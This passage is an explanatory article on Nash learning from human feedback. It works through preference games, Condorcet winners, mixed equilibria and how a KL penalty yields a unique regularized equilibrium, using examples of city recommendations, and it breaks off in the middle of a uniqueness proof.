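# KL regularization and mixed equilibria as sources of randomness in Nash-trained language models

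## Preference games, equilibria and the KL penalty

Nash learning from human feedback trains a language model on people's judgments about which of two responses is better. Developers turn those judgments into the payoffs of a two-player game and train the model toward a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither player can gain by changing only their own. In practice, they also penalize the model for drifting from an earlier version of itself, measuring the drift with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. A model trained this way can answer the same prompt differently each time, either because the equilibrium itself may require randomizing, as in rock-paper-scissors, or because the KL penalty may keep the model from settling on one response.

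Suppose many people ask a model which Italian city to visit for a long weekend, and the only possible answers are Rome and Naples. The model could recommend Rome every time, or it could recommend Rome to most people and Naples to the rest. A user who is told Rome cannot tell which kind of model gave the answer, but over thousands of conversations only the second kind recommends Naples. If more people prefer the answer "Rome", what in the training would make the model vary its answer?

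### Policies and preferences

A language model writes a response one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and the probability of the whole response is the product of its token probabilities. The model's policy, written π, is the resulting probability distribution over responses to a given prompt. For example, a policy might give "Rome" probability 0.7 and "Naples" 0.3. The support of a policy is the set of responses with positive probability, which in this example includes both cities.

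Developers can sharpen this distribution when they sample from the finished model, in the extreme by always choosing the most likely token. OpenAI researchers did this for the final human evaluations in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) because it produced better summaries. The equilibrium and the KL penalty act earlier, shaping the policy itself during training.

The raw material of the training is a set of comparisons. The preference probability, P(y beats y'), is the chance that a randomly chosen person prefers response y to response y'. It is seldom close to zero or one, since even careful judges disagree: in the summarization project the researchers agreed with one another on only about 73 percent of a sample of comparisons. The margin is the preference probability minus one half. If 60 percent of people prefer the answer "Rome" to the answer "Naples", Rome's margin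 is 0.1. (Some papers subtract the two opposing probabilities instead, which doubles the figure.)

Most training methods compress these probabilities into scores. Under the Bradley–Terry model each response y has a score r(y), and the preference probability is a logistic function of the difference between two scores:

P(y beats y') = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(y) − r(y'))))

Equal scores give a probability of one half, and a lead of about 0.405 gives Rome its 60 percent probability. In standard reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers fit a reward model, a network that assigns such scores, to a large set of human comparisons. They then train the policy to produce high-scoring responses, usually with a KL penalty.

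If response A scores above B and B scores above C, then A must score above C. The majority preferences that scores describe are therefore transitive, meaning that they rank the responses from best to worst. Real majority preferences can instead form a cycle, in which one majority prefers A to B, another prefers B to C, and a third prefers C to A. No assignment of scores can reproduce a cycle. As Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, cycles can arise even when every individual ranks the responses consistently, because the majorities consist of different people.

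### The preference game

This limitation was one of the motives for Nash learning. In *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024) replaced the reward model with a preference model, a network that takes two responses and directly estimates the probability that one is preferred to the other. Such a model can represent a cycle, but it does not give any response a score to maximize, so they took their training goal from game theory.

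In the preference game, two players each pick a policy, and each player's payoff is the probability that its policy's response wins the comparison. The payoffs add up to one, so the game is constant-sum. During training, the opponent is typically some version of the same model. If only Rome and Naples are available and 60 percent of people prefer Rome, the payoffs are as follows, with the first player's listed first.

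| | Second player answers Rome | Second player answers Naples |
|---|---|---|
| **First player answers Rome** | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.6, 0.4 |
| **First player answers Naples** | 0.4, 0.6 | 0.5, 0.5 |

A player uses a pure strategy if it always gives the same response, and a mixed strategy if it randomizes over several. The payoff of a mixed strategy is the average payoff of its responses, weighted by how often the player gives each one. A player who answers Rome 70 percent of the time earns 0.57 against an opponent who always answers Naples, and 0.47 against one who always answers Rome.

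A Nash equilibrium is a pair of policies in which neither player can raise its payoff by changing only its own policy. In the table, answering Rome earns 0.1 more than answering Naples whatever the opponent does, so both players always answer Rome and the equilibrium is pure. If people were evenly split between the cities, every cell would be 0.5 and every pair of policies would be an equilibrium, including mixed ones, but neither player would need to mix. Mixing can be necessary only when there are three or more possible responses.

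Munos and colleagues look for the policy whose lowest payoff, over all the opponents it might meet, is as high as possible. Because the game is symmetric, that lowest payoff is exactly one half, so an equilibrium policy wins at least half of its comparisons on average against any other policy. Voting theorists described the same object, which they call a maximal lottery, long before language models existed. Halpern and colleagues trace it to work by Germain Kreweras and Peter Fishburn on elections that have no clear majority winner.

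The game so far has no penalty. We call its equilibria unpenalized, and any randomness in them comes from the preferences alone.

### The reference policy and the penalty

The penalty requires a fixed point of comparison. This is the reference policy, μ, usually the model as it stood before preference training, when it had learned to write from a large body of text and often from examples of good answers as well. The KL divergence of a policy from the reference is

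KL(π, μ) = Σ π(y) log(π(y) / μ(y))

where the sum runs over all responses. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Suppose that the reference recommends each city half the time. A policy that recommends Rome 90 percent of the time then has a divergence of 0.9 × log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37 with natural logarithms. Always recommending Rome gives about 0.69.

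The divergence depends on how likely the reference was to give each response. If the reference recommended Rome nine times in ten, always recommending Rome would have a divergence of 0.11, while always recommending Naples would have one of 2.30. The divergence is infinite if the trained model gives any probability to a response that has zero probability under the reference.

Developers multiply the divergence by a penalty strength, τ (often written β in RLHF papers), and subtract the result from the payoff. With the even reference and τ = 0.1, a player who always answers Rome loses 0.069, most of Rome's margin of 0.1. In the penalized preference game, each player's penalty depends only on its own divergence, and the equilibrium is the regularized equilibrium, π_τ.

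The strength of the KL penalty does not fully determine how far the trained model ends up from the reference model. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) found that training runs with the same strength sometimes ended at quite different divergences, so in some experiments they adjusted the strength during training to steer the divergence toward a chosen value.

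The KL penalty is linked to randomness through entropy, −Σ π(y) log π(y), which measures how spread out a policy π is. For two responses, entropy is 0.69 when each has probability one half, 0.33 for a split of 90 to 10, and zero when only one response is possible. The KL divergence equals minus the entropy of the policy, minus the average of log μ(y) over the responses that the policy produces. Penalizing divergence therefore rewards the policy both for spreading out and for choosing responses that are likely under the reference μ. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024) separates the same two parts in its derivation and connects the second to fluency, since text that is likely under the original model tends to be well-formed.

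### Why developers add the penalty

Much of the case for the KL penalty rests on errors in the learned model of human judgment. A reward model or preference model is trained on a limited sample of responses, mostly generated by the reference model or something close to it. Its estimates are unreliable for responses far from that sample, and training tends to favor the responses it overestimates.

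Researchers on the summarization project tested this by training a series of policies against one reward model with different penalty strengths, then asking people to compare the resulting summaries with reference summaries from the dataset. A little optimization improved the summaries. As the policies moved further from the reference policy, people rated the summaries lower than the reward model predicted, and eventually its scores were anti-correlated with human preferences. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still gives the exploitation of reward-model errors as the reason RLHF typically includes the penalty. Munos and colleagues extend this argument to the preference game. They introduce the penalty for cases where the preference model is more accurate on responses from the reference policy, and for cases where the trained model has to stay close to a policy already known to be safe.

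The other practical reason for the KL penalty is to keep text fluent. In some experiments, Ziegler and colleagues trained a model to continue passages from books in a positive or vividly descriptive style. They asked people to judge only the style and relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic. They note that optimizing for positive sentiment alone, without a constraint, would lead to incoherent text.

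In reward-based training, at least, the KL penalty was also meant to preserve randomness. Both OpenAI projects describe it as an entropy bonus, and *Learning to summarize from human feedback* says that it encourages exploration and deters the policy from collapsing to a single mode. Munos and colleagues argue for the penalty without mentioning diversity, which they seek in the equilibrium instead.

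Some developers drop the KL penalty. Training for mathematical and other reasoning tasks often moves a model far from its starting point on purpose, and *Magistral* (2025), from the French company Mistral, found that the penalty mostly hindered such training. By contrast, *Scaling Up RL* (2025), also on reasoning, found that entropy fell sharply early in training when nothing was done to prevent it, and that a small KL term slowed the fall and made training more stable. Neither project trained a model on a preference game, but their disagreement is a reminder that the penalty is optional and that its drawbacks depend on the task.

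### Two accounts of the randomness

Munos and colleagues argue that the equilibrium preserves variety. In their example, a population contains three types of people with conflicting tastes. The unpenalized equilibrium spreads its probability almost evenly over three responses, while reward maximization picks a single one, and they consider the spread more faithful to the diversity of human preferences. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, make a stronger claim. They worry that a model which always gives one response, even a widely preferred one, can suppress minority preferences, especially when the prompt asks for an opinion rather than a fact. They argue that Nash learning can preserve those preferences "without explicit regularization", and they analyze the limit in which the penalty strength goes to zero,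 where any remaining mixing must come from the game.

Work on reward-based training attributes the policy's randomness to the KL penalty. Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback*, observe that the policy which maximizes a reward is typically deterministic, whereas the best policy under a reward with a KL penalty is random, and so closer to how generative models behave in practice. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, had similarly argued that training without the penalty amounts to a search for the highest-scoring text, and that the optimal policy puts all its probability on that text (or on the tied texts, if several share the top score). This would happen even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly.

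With the penalty, the optimal policy in reward-based training gives each response a probability proportional to μ(y) exp(r(y)/τ), so training reweights the reference. For the even reference and Rome's lead of 0.405 in score, the optimal policy recommends Rome 60 percent of the time at τ = 1 and about 98 percent of the time at τ = 0.1. As τ approaches zero, the probability of recommending Naples does too.

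These accounts do not contradict each other, because they concern different kinds of training. A reward maximizer has no opponent, so equilibrium mixing cannot arise there, and Liu and colleagues deliberately leave out the KL penalty. The two sources of randomness are harder to separate in Nash learning as developers practise it, which according to Halpern and colleagues combines the game with a KL penalty. The main algorithm of Munos and colleagues also combines them, and it converges to the regularized equilibrium, where the preferences and the reference policy both influence the same probabilities. If a model trained in this way recommends Rome to one user and Naples to the next, one cannot tell from the answers alone which of the two influences is responsible.

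## When the equilibrium without a penalty is one response, and when it mixes

If there is a Condorcet winner, a response that a majority prefers to every other response, both players always give it in an equilibrium without a penalty. If there is none, and no two responses tie, both players have to randomize.

### Why a Condorcet winner rules out mixing

Liu and colleagues prove both statements for a finite set of responses without ties, meaning that no two different responses have a preference probability of exactly one half. The proof uses the symmetry of the game. Either player can earn one half by copying the other's strategy, so both earn exactly one half at every equilibrium.

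Suppose that Rome is the Condorcet winner among many possible cities. If both players always answer Rome, each earns one half, and a player who switched to another city would earn less. This is therefore an equilibrium. To show that it is the only one, suppose that at some other equilibrium one player uses a policy π that sometimes names a different city. By always answering Rome, the opponent would earn

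½ π(Rome) + Σ π(y) P(Rome beats y)

where the sum runs over the other cities. Every preference probability in the sum is above one half, so the total is above one half as well. But at an equilibrium no policy can earn the opponent more than one half, so the supposed equilibrium cannot exist.

The converse also holds. Suppose that at some equilibrium one player always gives the response y\*. No response gives the opponent a win rate above one half, so nothing beats y\*. If there are no ties, y\* must then beat every other response, which makes it a Condorcet winner. So when there is no Condorcet winner, every equilibrium policy mixes over at least three responses. If a policy used only two, the opponent could always give the better of the two and win more than half the time.

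This argument holds for a majority of any size. If Rome and Naples are the only answers and 50.1 percent of people prefer Rome, the equilibrium policy always recommends Rome, just as it would if 99 percent preferred it.

When majority preferences are transitive and have no ties, a Condorcet winner always exists, so the unpenalized equilibrium is deterministic. A path that starts at any response and keeps moving to one that beats the current one can never return to an earlier response, because transitive preferences have no cycles. The path must therefore end, and it can end only at a response that nothing beats, which, without ties, beats all the others.

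The Bradley–Terry model is a special case in which the highest-scoring response is the Condorcet winner. That response is also the best choice whatever the other player does, because a higher score raises a response's chance of winning against every opponent. Reward maximization without a penalty picks the same response, so if people's preferences fit the Bradley–Terry model, replacing the reward with a game does not by itself add variety.

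When preferences are transitive but don't fit the Bradley–Terry model, the two methods may choose different responses, but each still chooses only one. Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025), in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, tested this on a small language model, Gemma 2 2B, with a prompt that asked for a favorite color. They generated 2,048 comparisons from an artificial population in which two fifths ranked red first, green second and blue third, and three fifths ranked blue first, red second and green third. Blue is the Condorcet winner, since 60 percent prefer it to each of the other colors, but red wins more comparisons overall because everyone prefers it to green. Each trained model gave the same answer almost every time, red after training on a reward and blue after self-play on the preference game.

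### Why a cycle is not enough

Transitive preferences never require mixing, and a cycle doesn't always require it. Liu and colleagues show the second point with four responses, here called A, B, C and D. Each entry in the table is the probability that a person prefers the row response to the column response.

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.47 |
| **B** | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.48 |
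| **C** | 0.54 | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| **D** | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.50 |

A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, so the preferences contain a cycle. But D beats all three, which makes it the Condorcet winner, and without a penalty both players always give D at equilibrium. They do so even though D's margins are small. The largest margin in the table is C's 0.04 over A.

A language model might well have a response like D available, because a single response can cover several options. Suppose majority preferences among Rome, Naples and Venice form a cycle, but most people prefer an answer that recommends Rome for its ruins, Naples for its food and Venice for its canals to any answer that names only one city. The equilibrium policy then gives everyone the same three-city answer.

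Without ties, then, required mixing always involves a cycle, but a cycle requires mixing only if no response stands above it.

### Ties and paraphrases

Liu and colleagues defend the no-ties assumption as practical. They note that a tie is impossible if an odd number of people each rank the responses strictly, and argue that a more precise comparison can resolve any tie that does occur. This is reasonable for elections with a handful of candidates, but a language model chooses among whole texts, many of which differ only in wording. "I would go to Rome" and "Rome would be my choice" are different responses in the game, but few people would care which one they received.

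People who are indifferent still have to click on something when a developer asks them to compare two responses. Maura-Rivero and colleagues assume that they pick at random. Each indifferent person then adds half a vote to each side, and a pair of paraphrases ends up with a preference probability close to one half. (They add that developers should randomize the order in which the two responses appear, because people may tend to pick whichever comes first.)

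Suppose that two responses tie exactly and each beats every other response. A policy that mixes the two in any proportion earns one half against either of them and more than one half against any other response. No opponent can exploit it, so every mixture is an equilibrium policy, including always giving one of the two. No other response can appear in an equilibrium policy, for the same reason that none can appear alongside a Condorcet winner. As when people are evenly split between two cities, an equilibrium policy can be random but doesn't have to be, and the preferences don't favor one mixture over another. The KL penalty selects one mixture, as a later section explains.

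Any mixture of equilibrium policies is also an equilibrium policy, because if two policies each earn at least one half against every response, so does any mixture of them. Voting theorists call these policies maximal lotteries and this property convexity. *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice Revisited* (2026) includes convexity in its definition of a probabilistic voting rule, which turns people's rankings into probabilities over the candidates, so such a rule can return a set of lotteries for one election.

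The theorem also applies to near-ties. If 50.1 percent of people prefer one phrasing to the other, the unpenalized equilibrium is that phrasing alone. If the figure falls to 49.9 percent, the equilibrium switches entirely to the other phrasing. But the choice of phrasing barely changes a player's chance of winning. In the first case, against an opponent who always gives the better phrasing, a player who does the same wins with probability 0.5, one who mixes the two evenly wins with probability 0.4995, and one who always gives the worse phrasing wins with probability 0.499. A training algorithm that finds the equilibrium approximately could therefore stop at almost any mixture of the two.

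Small departures from 0.5 in a learned preference model may also be estimation error. If the population is indifferent between two phrasings, a network trained on a finite sample will still tend to estimate a preference such as 0.503 or 0.496, and in the exact equilibrium of the estimated game this error counts as a majority preference. Variety in wording is therefore a poor guide to whether the preferences call for mixing, because such errors can remove it from an exact equilibrium, while an approximate equilibrium can have it even when the preferences are transitive.

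*Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* (Brandl, Brandt and Seedig, 2015) uses a property called cloning-consistency. Clones are options that everyone ranks next to one another, as people might rank several phrasings of one recommendation. Maximal lotteries are cloning-consistent, which means that adding clones of one option does not change the probabilities of the others. If an equilibrium recommends Rome a third of the time and someone adds nine more phrasings of that recommendation, the ten phrasings together still receive one third. How they divide it depends on the preferences among them. If a majority slightly prefers one phrasing to each of the others, that phrasing gets the whole third.

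### The weights in a three-way cycle

The simplest case of required mixing has three responses and no ties, with A beating B, B beating C, and C beating A. Write m(A, B) for A's margin over B, so that m(A, B), m(B, C) and m(C, A) are all positive. A player with policy π then earns the following amounts above or below one half, depending on the opponent's response:

- against A: π(C) m(C, A) − π(B) m(A, B)
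- against B: π(A) m(A, B) − π(C) m(B, C)
- against C: π(B) m(B, C) − π(A) m(C, A)

None of these amounts can be negative at an equilibrium, because if one were, the opponent could earn more than one half by always giving the corresponding response. The policy must also use all three responses. If it never gave A, the amount against B would be negative unless it also never gave C, and a policy that always gives B loses to A. The same argument rules out leaving out B or C.

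Now let the opponent use the same policy π. The player must break even, so the three amounts, weighted by π(A), π(B) and π(C), average to zero. Since none is negative and every weight is positive, all three must be zero. Solving the equations gives

π(A) : π(B) : π(C) = m(B, C) : m(C, A) : m(A, B)

Each response's weight is proportional to the margin between the other two, and the equilibrium is unique.

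The formula can give surprising results. Suppose that 60 percent of people prefer Rome to Naples, 56 percent prefer Naples to Venice, and 54 percent prefer Venice to Rome. The margins are 0.10, 0.06 and 0.04, which add up to 0.20.

| | Average win rate against the other two | Equilibrium weight |
|---|---|---|
| **Rome** | 53% | 30% |
| **Naples** | 48% | 20% |
| **Venice** | 49% | 50% |

Venice loses slightly more often than it wins, yet the equilibrium policy recommends it half the time because Rome beats Naples by a large margin. A policy that leaned toward Naples would lose heavily to an opponent who always answered Rome, and Venice is the only answer that beats Rome. The equilibrium weights are set to avoid exploitation, so they need not follow each response's average performance.

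The equilibrium weights depend only on the ratios of the margins. If every margin in the example were a hundred times smaller, so that only 50.1 percent of people preferred Rome to Naples, the weights would still be 30, 20 and 50 percent. Weak preferences can therefore require as much mixing as strong ones. The mixture can also be very uneven. If A beats B with a margin of 0.30 and the other two margins are 0.01, C receives about 94 percent of the probability and A and B about 3 percent each. This policy has an entropy of 0.28, lower than a 90 to 10 split between two responses, so someone who samples only a few answers may think it is almost deterministic.

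The same formula applies to the cycle in Liu and colleagues' table. Without D, the equilibrium would give B two thirds of the probability and A and C one sixth each. With D available, it gives all three zero probability.

Maura-Rivero and colleagues also trained their small model on a cycle among the three colors, with a third of the artificial population holding each of three rotated rankings. All three margins are then equal, so the formula gives each color a probability of one third. The model trained on the game gave each color about 33 percent of the time. The model trained on a reward always gave the same color, green in that run, although nothing in the preferences favored it. This experiment shows that a mixed equilibrium can produce randomness in a language model's answers when the comparisons contain a clean cycle and the model has only three answers to choose from.

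### Weights are not shares of support

In the three-type example of Munos and colleagues, people's preferences among responses form a three-way cycle. Type 1 always prefers y2 to y1, type 2 always prefers y1 to y3, and type 3 always prefers y3 to y2. Each type is evenly split on every other pair. Type 1 makes up 1/3 − ε of the population, and types 2 and 3 make up 1/3 + ε/2 each, for a small ε.

A type that is certain about a pair adds half its share of the population to the margin, and evenly split types add nothing. The margins are therefore:

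- y2 over y1: 1/6 − ε/2
- y1 over y3: 1/6 + ε/4
- y3 over y2: 1/6 + ε/4

The three margins add up to one half, so dividing each by the total doubles it. The margin between y2 and y3 gives y1 a weight of 1/3 + ε/2, and the margin between y1 and y3 gives y2 the same weight. The margin between y1 and y2 gives y3 a weight of 1/3 − ε. Munos and colleagues report the same three weights.

They favor this equilibrium because it gives close to equal probability to three responses, "one being preferred by each category of humans". This description is accurate when ε is close to zero, but the weights then match the group sizes only because the groups are nearly equal, as the following figures for ε = 0.2 show.

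| Response | Type that prefers it | Share of the population | Equilibrium weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| **y1** | Type 2 | 43% | 43% |
| **y2** | Type 1 | 13% | 43% |
| **y3** | Type 3 | 43% | 13% |

The smallest group sees its preferred response 43 percent of the time, while type 3, which is more than three times as large, sees its own 13 percent of the time. The weight of y3 depends on the margin between y1 and y2, and that margin is narrow because only the rare type 1 prefers one of the two to the other.

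Munos and colleagues also point out that the equilibrium changes smoothly as the mix of types changes, whereas reward maximization jumps from always giving y1 to always giving y2 as ε passes through zero. This advantage in their example comes from the cycle. With only two responses, the unpenalized equilibrium jumps in the same way when the majority preference switches from one response to the other.

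Random dictatorship is a voting rule that reproduces shares of support. It picks one person at random and adopts that person's favorite response, so each response's probability equals the share of people who rank it first. If the choice is between Rome and Naples and 60 percent of people prefer Rome, random dictatorship recommends Rome 60 percent of the time, while the equilibrium without a penalty recommends it every time. A developer who wants a model's answers to match the distribution of opinion therefore wants something closer to random dictatorship than to a Nash equilibrium.

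Voting theorists' reasons for favoring maximal lotteries include the respect for clones described above and population-consistency, which requires that if two separate groups of voters would each choose the same lottery, the combined group should choose it too. Brandl, Brandt and Seedig show that no rule without randomness can satisfy both requirements. They also show that maximal lotteries are the only rule that combines population-consistency with a stronger clone requirement, which also governs how clones share their probability. Random dictatorship fails this stronger requirement. In this literature, the purpose of randomness is to make the rule consistent across electorates and lists of candidates, not to represent minorities. Whenever there is a Condorcet winner, a maximal lottery gives it all the probability, even if a minority prefers another candidate.

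Maura-Rivero and colleagues prove that these results carry over to unpenalized Nash learning, provided that indifference counts as half a vote for each side. The limit on what mixing can do for minority views also carries over, so a view held by 45 percent of people receives no weight if a majority prefers some other response to every alternative. The minority preferences that Liu and colleagues describe as preserved are for responses in a cycle with no response above it.

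### Which responses can appear

With more than three responses, the formula for the weights no longer applies, but Liu and colleagues show which responses an equilibrium policy can use. When there are no ties, majority preferences divide the responses into ranked groups. Every response in a higher group beats every response in a lower one, and each group is either a single response or a set whose members all lie on one cycle. The highest group is called the Smith set or top cycle. If there is a Condorcet winner, the Smith set contains only that response. In the table with A, B, C and D, the Smith set is D alone, and A, B and C form a cycle in the group below it.

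The support of every unpenalized equilibrium policy lies inside the Smith set. To see why, take a policy that gives some probability to responses outside it. The opponent can copy only the part of the policy that lies inside the Smith set, scaled up so that its probabilities add to one. Against the inside part of the original policy, this copy earns exactly one half, because it has the same proportions. Against the outside part it earns more than one half, because every response in the Smith set beats every response outside. In total it earns more than one half, which is impossible at an equilibrium. (If the original policy has no inside part at all, the opponent can simply give any response in the Smith set.)

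This makes the theorem about Condorcet winners a special case of a more general rule. It also means that lower-ranked responses cannot add variety. An incoherent answer, or one that a majority considers worse than every serious answer, has probability zero at the equilibrium, however many cycles the better ones form.

A response in the Smith set can still be outside the equilibrium's support. In another example from Liu and colleagues, a cycle runs through all four responses: y1 beats y2, y2 beats y3, y3 beats y4 and y4 beats y1. Also, y3 beats y1 and y2 beats y4. Each of these wins has probability 2/3. The unique equilibrium plays y1, y2 and y3 with probability 1/3 each and never plays y4. This is because y4 beats only y1, while y3 beats y1 just as often and also beats y4. An opponent who always played y4 would win with probability 4/9 against the equilibrium policy, so neither player has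 a reason to use it.

An example from Liu and colleagues shows that Nash learning need not preserve preferences for every response, even when the Smith set contains them all, although they suggest that it could. For a language model, the Smith set may contain an enormous number of texts while an equilibrium uses only a few.

### Changing the payoff

In the preference game as Munos and colleagues define it, a player's payoff is the preference probability itself. In *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment*, Shi, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied how much depends on that choice by letting the payoff be Ψ(P(y beats y')) for any function Ψ. The ordinary game uses Ψ(t) = t. If preferences fit the Bradley–Terry model and Ψ is the log-odds, Ψ(t) = log(t/(1 − t)), the payoff is the difference between the two responses' scores, and the game reduces to reward maximization. For some choices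 of Ψ, the game is not symmetric between the two players, so Shi and colleagues study the equilibrium policies of the first player, who represents the trained model.

The results about Condorcet winners hold for almost any reasonable choice of Ψ. The model gives the Condorcet winner whenever there is one if and only if Ψ assigns a majority at least as high a value as a tie, and a minority a strictly lower value than a tie. Ψ can meet these conditions without being monotonic. The result also covers errors in a learned preference model, since Shi and colleagues treat its estimates as a distorted version of the true probabilities. If the learned model has the correct majority for every pair and assigns one half to a response against itself, the Condorcet winner is still the unique outcome.

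Keeping the equilibrium mixed when there is no Condorcet winner requires a further condition. For functions that satisfy the first condition and have no jump at one half, Shi and colleagues prove that the model always mixes in such cases if and only if

Ψ(t) + Ψ(1 − t) ≥ 2Ψ(1/2) for every t

The condition requires the average of the payoffs for winning and losing the same comparison to be at least the payoff for a tie. This is sufficient because the model could copy its opponent's policy, and each pair of mirrored comparisons would then average at least the tie payoff. If the model always gave one response, the opponent could choose a response that beats it and push the payoff below that level, so always giving one response cannot be an equilibrium.

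A payoff that weights losses more heavily than wins can break the condition. Suppose a win adds its margin to the payoff while a loss subtracts twice its margin. Three responses form a cycle in which every margin is 0.10, and a fourth response loses to each of them by a margin of only 0.01. Against an opponent who spreads evenly over the cycle, any response in the cycle earns (0 + 0.10 − 0.20)/3, or about −0.033, while the fourth response earns −0.02. At the equilibrium, the model always gives the fourth response, although 51 percent of people prefer each of the others to it. Shi and colleagues use this type of game to prove that the condition is necessary. A cycle among the best responses therefore guarantees variety only if the payoff weights wins and losses evenly enough.

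To keep the support inside the Smith set, the condition has to hold with equality, so that wins and losses balance exactly around a tie. The ordinary payoff and the log-odds both satisfy this. A learned preference model satisfies it only if its estimates for the two orders of a pair of responses add up to one. According to Shi and colleagues, several preference models used in practice, including that of Munos and colleagues, do not guarantee this.

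The exact weights are more sensitive to the choice of Ψ. When wins and losses are equal in size, the three-cycle formula still holds, with each margin replaced by the amount by which Ψ exceeds its value at a tie. With log-odds, the weights for Rome, Naples and Venice hardly change, because the margins are small. Shi and colleagues also consider a payoff that records only which response has the majority. The theorems above don't cover this payoff because it jumps at one half, but they show separately that it also keeps the equilibrium mixed and inside the Smith set. When wins and losses are equal in size, it gives each city a weight of one third. People's preferences therefore largely determine whether the model mixes, but the proportions depend partly on the developer's choice of payoff.

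### Why no smooth payoff can match a target distribution

Developers who can change the weights by choosing the payoff might hope to find one whose equilibrium reproduces the distribution of opinion. Shi and colleagues call this goal preference matching. When preferences fit the Bradley–Terry model, the target is a policy π\* that gives each response a probability proportional to exp(r(y)). If 60 percent of people prefer Rome to Naples, this policy recommends Rome 60 percent of the time. Earlier work on reward-based training proposed the same target on the grounds that ignoring a minority completely is unwise when, say, 51 percent of people prefer one response and 49 percent the other.

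The ordinary game cannot reach this target, because Bradley–Terry preferences without ties always have a Condorcet winner and the equilibrium gives nothing else. The same goes for every payoff that respects Condorcet winners. Shi and colleagues prove that dropping this requirement does not help either. They consider payoffs that satisfy two conditions:

- A response earns the same constant, C, against itself in every game.
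- The payoff of response i against a different response j is f(π\*(i)/π\*(j)), where f is a smooth function that does not depend on the target or on n, the number of possible responses.

In the Bradley–Terry model, the preference probability depends only on the ratio of the two responses' target probabilities, so any smooth transformation of it also depends only on that ratio. The theorem states that no such payoff makes the target policy π\* the unique equilibrium policy for every π\* that gives all responses positive probability.

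The proof starts from the fact that if π\* is the unique equilibrium policy, it must earn the same amount against every response j:

C π\*(j) + Σ π\*(i) f(π\*(i)/π\*(j)) = the same value for every j

where the sum runs over the responses other than j. Since this has to hold for every target, it must remain true when a little probability moves from one response to another. With five or more responses, that requirement forces f to have the form f(x) = a/x + b, for some constants a and b. Substituting this into the left side gives

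b + (C + (n − 1)a − b) π\*(j)

which is the same for every j only if b = C + (n − 1)a. But f may not depend on n, so a must be zero and b must equal C. Every comparison then pays the same amount, every policy is an equilibrium, and the target is no longer unique.

The uniqueness requirement is necessary because a game with a constant payoff also has π\* among its equilibria, yet training on that game would not move a model toward π\*. The ban on using n, the number of possible responses, is more open to challenge. Shi and colleagues show that preference matching is possible if the payoff may depend on n. They reject this option because n is enormous and unknown for a language model, so a developer could not compute the payoff.

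The theorem does not cover every case. Shi and colleagues do not know whether a payoff that is continuous but not smooth could match the target, and they have no general definition of the target for preferences that do not fit the Bradley–Terry model. They also leave open what happens when developers add a penalty based on the reference policy. In reward-based training, researchers have already matched preferences by modifying that penalty.

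## How the KL penalty makes the equilibrium unique and random

With the KL penalty, the preference game has exactly one equilibrium, even if it had many before, and the equilibrium policy gives some probability to every response that the reference policy could produce. Both results hold for all preferences, even when there is a Condorcet winner, which the equilibrium policy would always give without the penalty.

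### The best reply to an opponent

When the first player uses policy π and the second uses π', the first player's penalized payoff is

P(π beats π') − τ KL(π, μ) + τ KL(π', μ)

Here P(π beats π') is the probability that a response drawn from π beats one drawn from π'. The last term adds the opponent's penalty to the first player's payoff. Munos and colleagues include it so that the two payoffs still add up to one. It does not affect the first player's choice, because it depends only on the opponent's policy.

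Now hold π' fixed. Each response y has a win rate, P(y beats π'), and the first player wants a high average win rate at a low divergence from μ. This is the problem that reward-based training solves, with the win rate in place of the reward, and the solution has the same form:

b(y) = μ(y) exp(P(y beats π')/τ) / Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. To check that b is the best reply, substitute it into the payoff. Apart from the opponent's term, a player who uses any policy π earns

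τ log Z − τ KL(π, b)

The first part is the same for every π. The second part is a loss that is zero only when π equals b, so b is the unique best reply.

At an equilibrium each player's policy is the best reply to the other's, and both players use the same policy, as the next part shows. The regularized equilibrium therefore satisfies

π_τ(y) ∝ μ(y) exp(P(y beats π_τ)/τ)

where ∝ means "is proportional to". Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, derive this equation for any preference model. Mathematicians call such a policy a fixed point, because it appears on both sides: it is the best reply to itself. Vojnović (2026), in *Aggregation Rules Induced by KL-Regularised Preference Dynamics on Networks*, sets the equation beside the formula for reward-based training, and the only difference is that the win rate against the policy itself replaces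 the reward. A reward stays the same throughout training, while a response's win rate can change as the policy changes.

### Why there is only one equilibrium

The penalized payoff is concave in the player's own policy and convex in the opponent's, so by a standard minimax theorem the game has at least one equilibrium.

The argument that the penalized game has only one equilibrium starts from the fact that equilibria of constant-sum games are interchangeable. Suppose (π₁, π₂) and (σ₁, σ₂) are both equilibria. Each player earns one half at both, since the penalized game is still symmetric. Playing π₁ guarantees the first player at least one half against any opponent, and σ₂ limits the first player to at most one half. At (π₁, σ₂), the first player therefore earns exactly one half and neither player can do better by switching policies, so this pair is an equilibrium too.

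It follows that π₁ and σ₁ are both best replies to σ₂. Each opponent has only one best reply, so π₁ and σ₁ are the same policy, and by the same reasoning so are π₂ and σ₂. The equilibrium is therefore unique. Swapping the players' policies in an equilibrium also gives an equilibrium, so both players must use the same policy.

The step about best replies depends on the KL penalty. Without it, the payoff is linear in the player's policy, so if two responses tie for the highest win rate, every mixture of them is also a best reply. The penalty makes the payoff strictly concave, so a blend of two different policies always has a higher payoff than the average of their separate payoffs, and the two policies cannot both be best replies.

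Munos and colleagues prove uniqueness by another route, in which the preferences cancel out. In a simplified version of their argument, take two policies π and σ that both satisfy the fixed-point equation. Subtracting one equation from the other, on the log scale, and averaging gives

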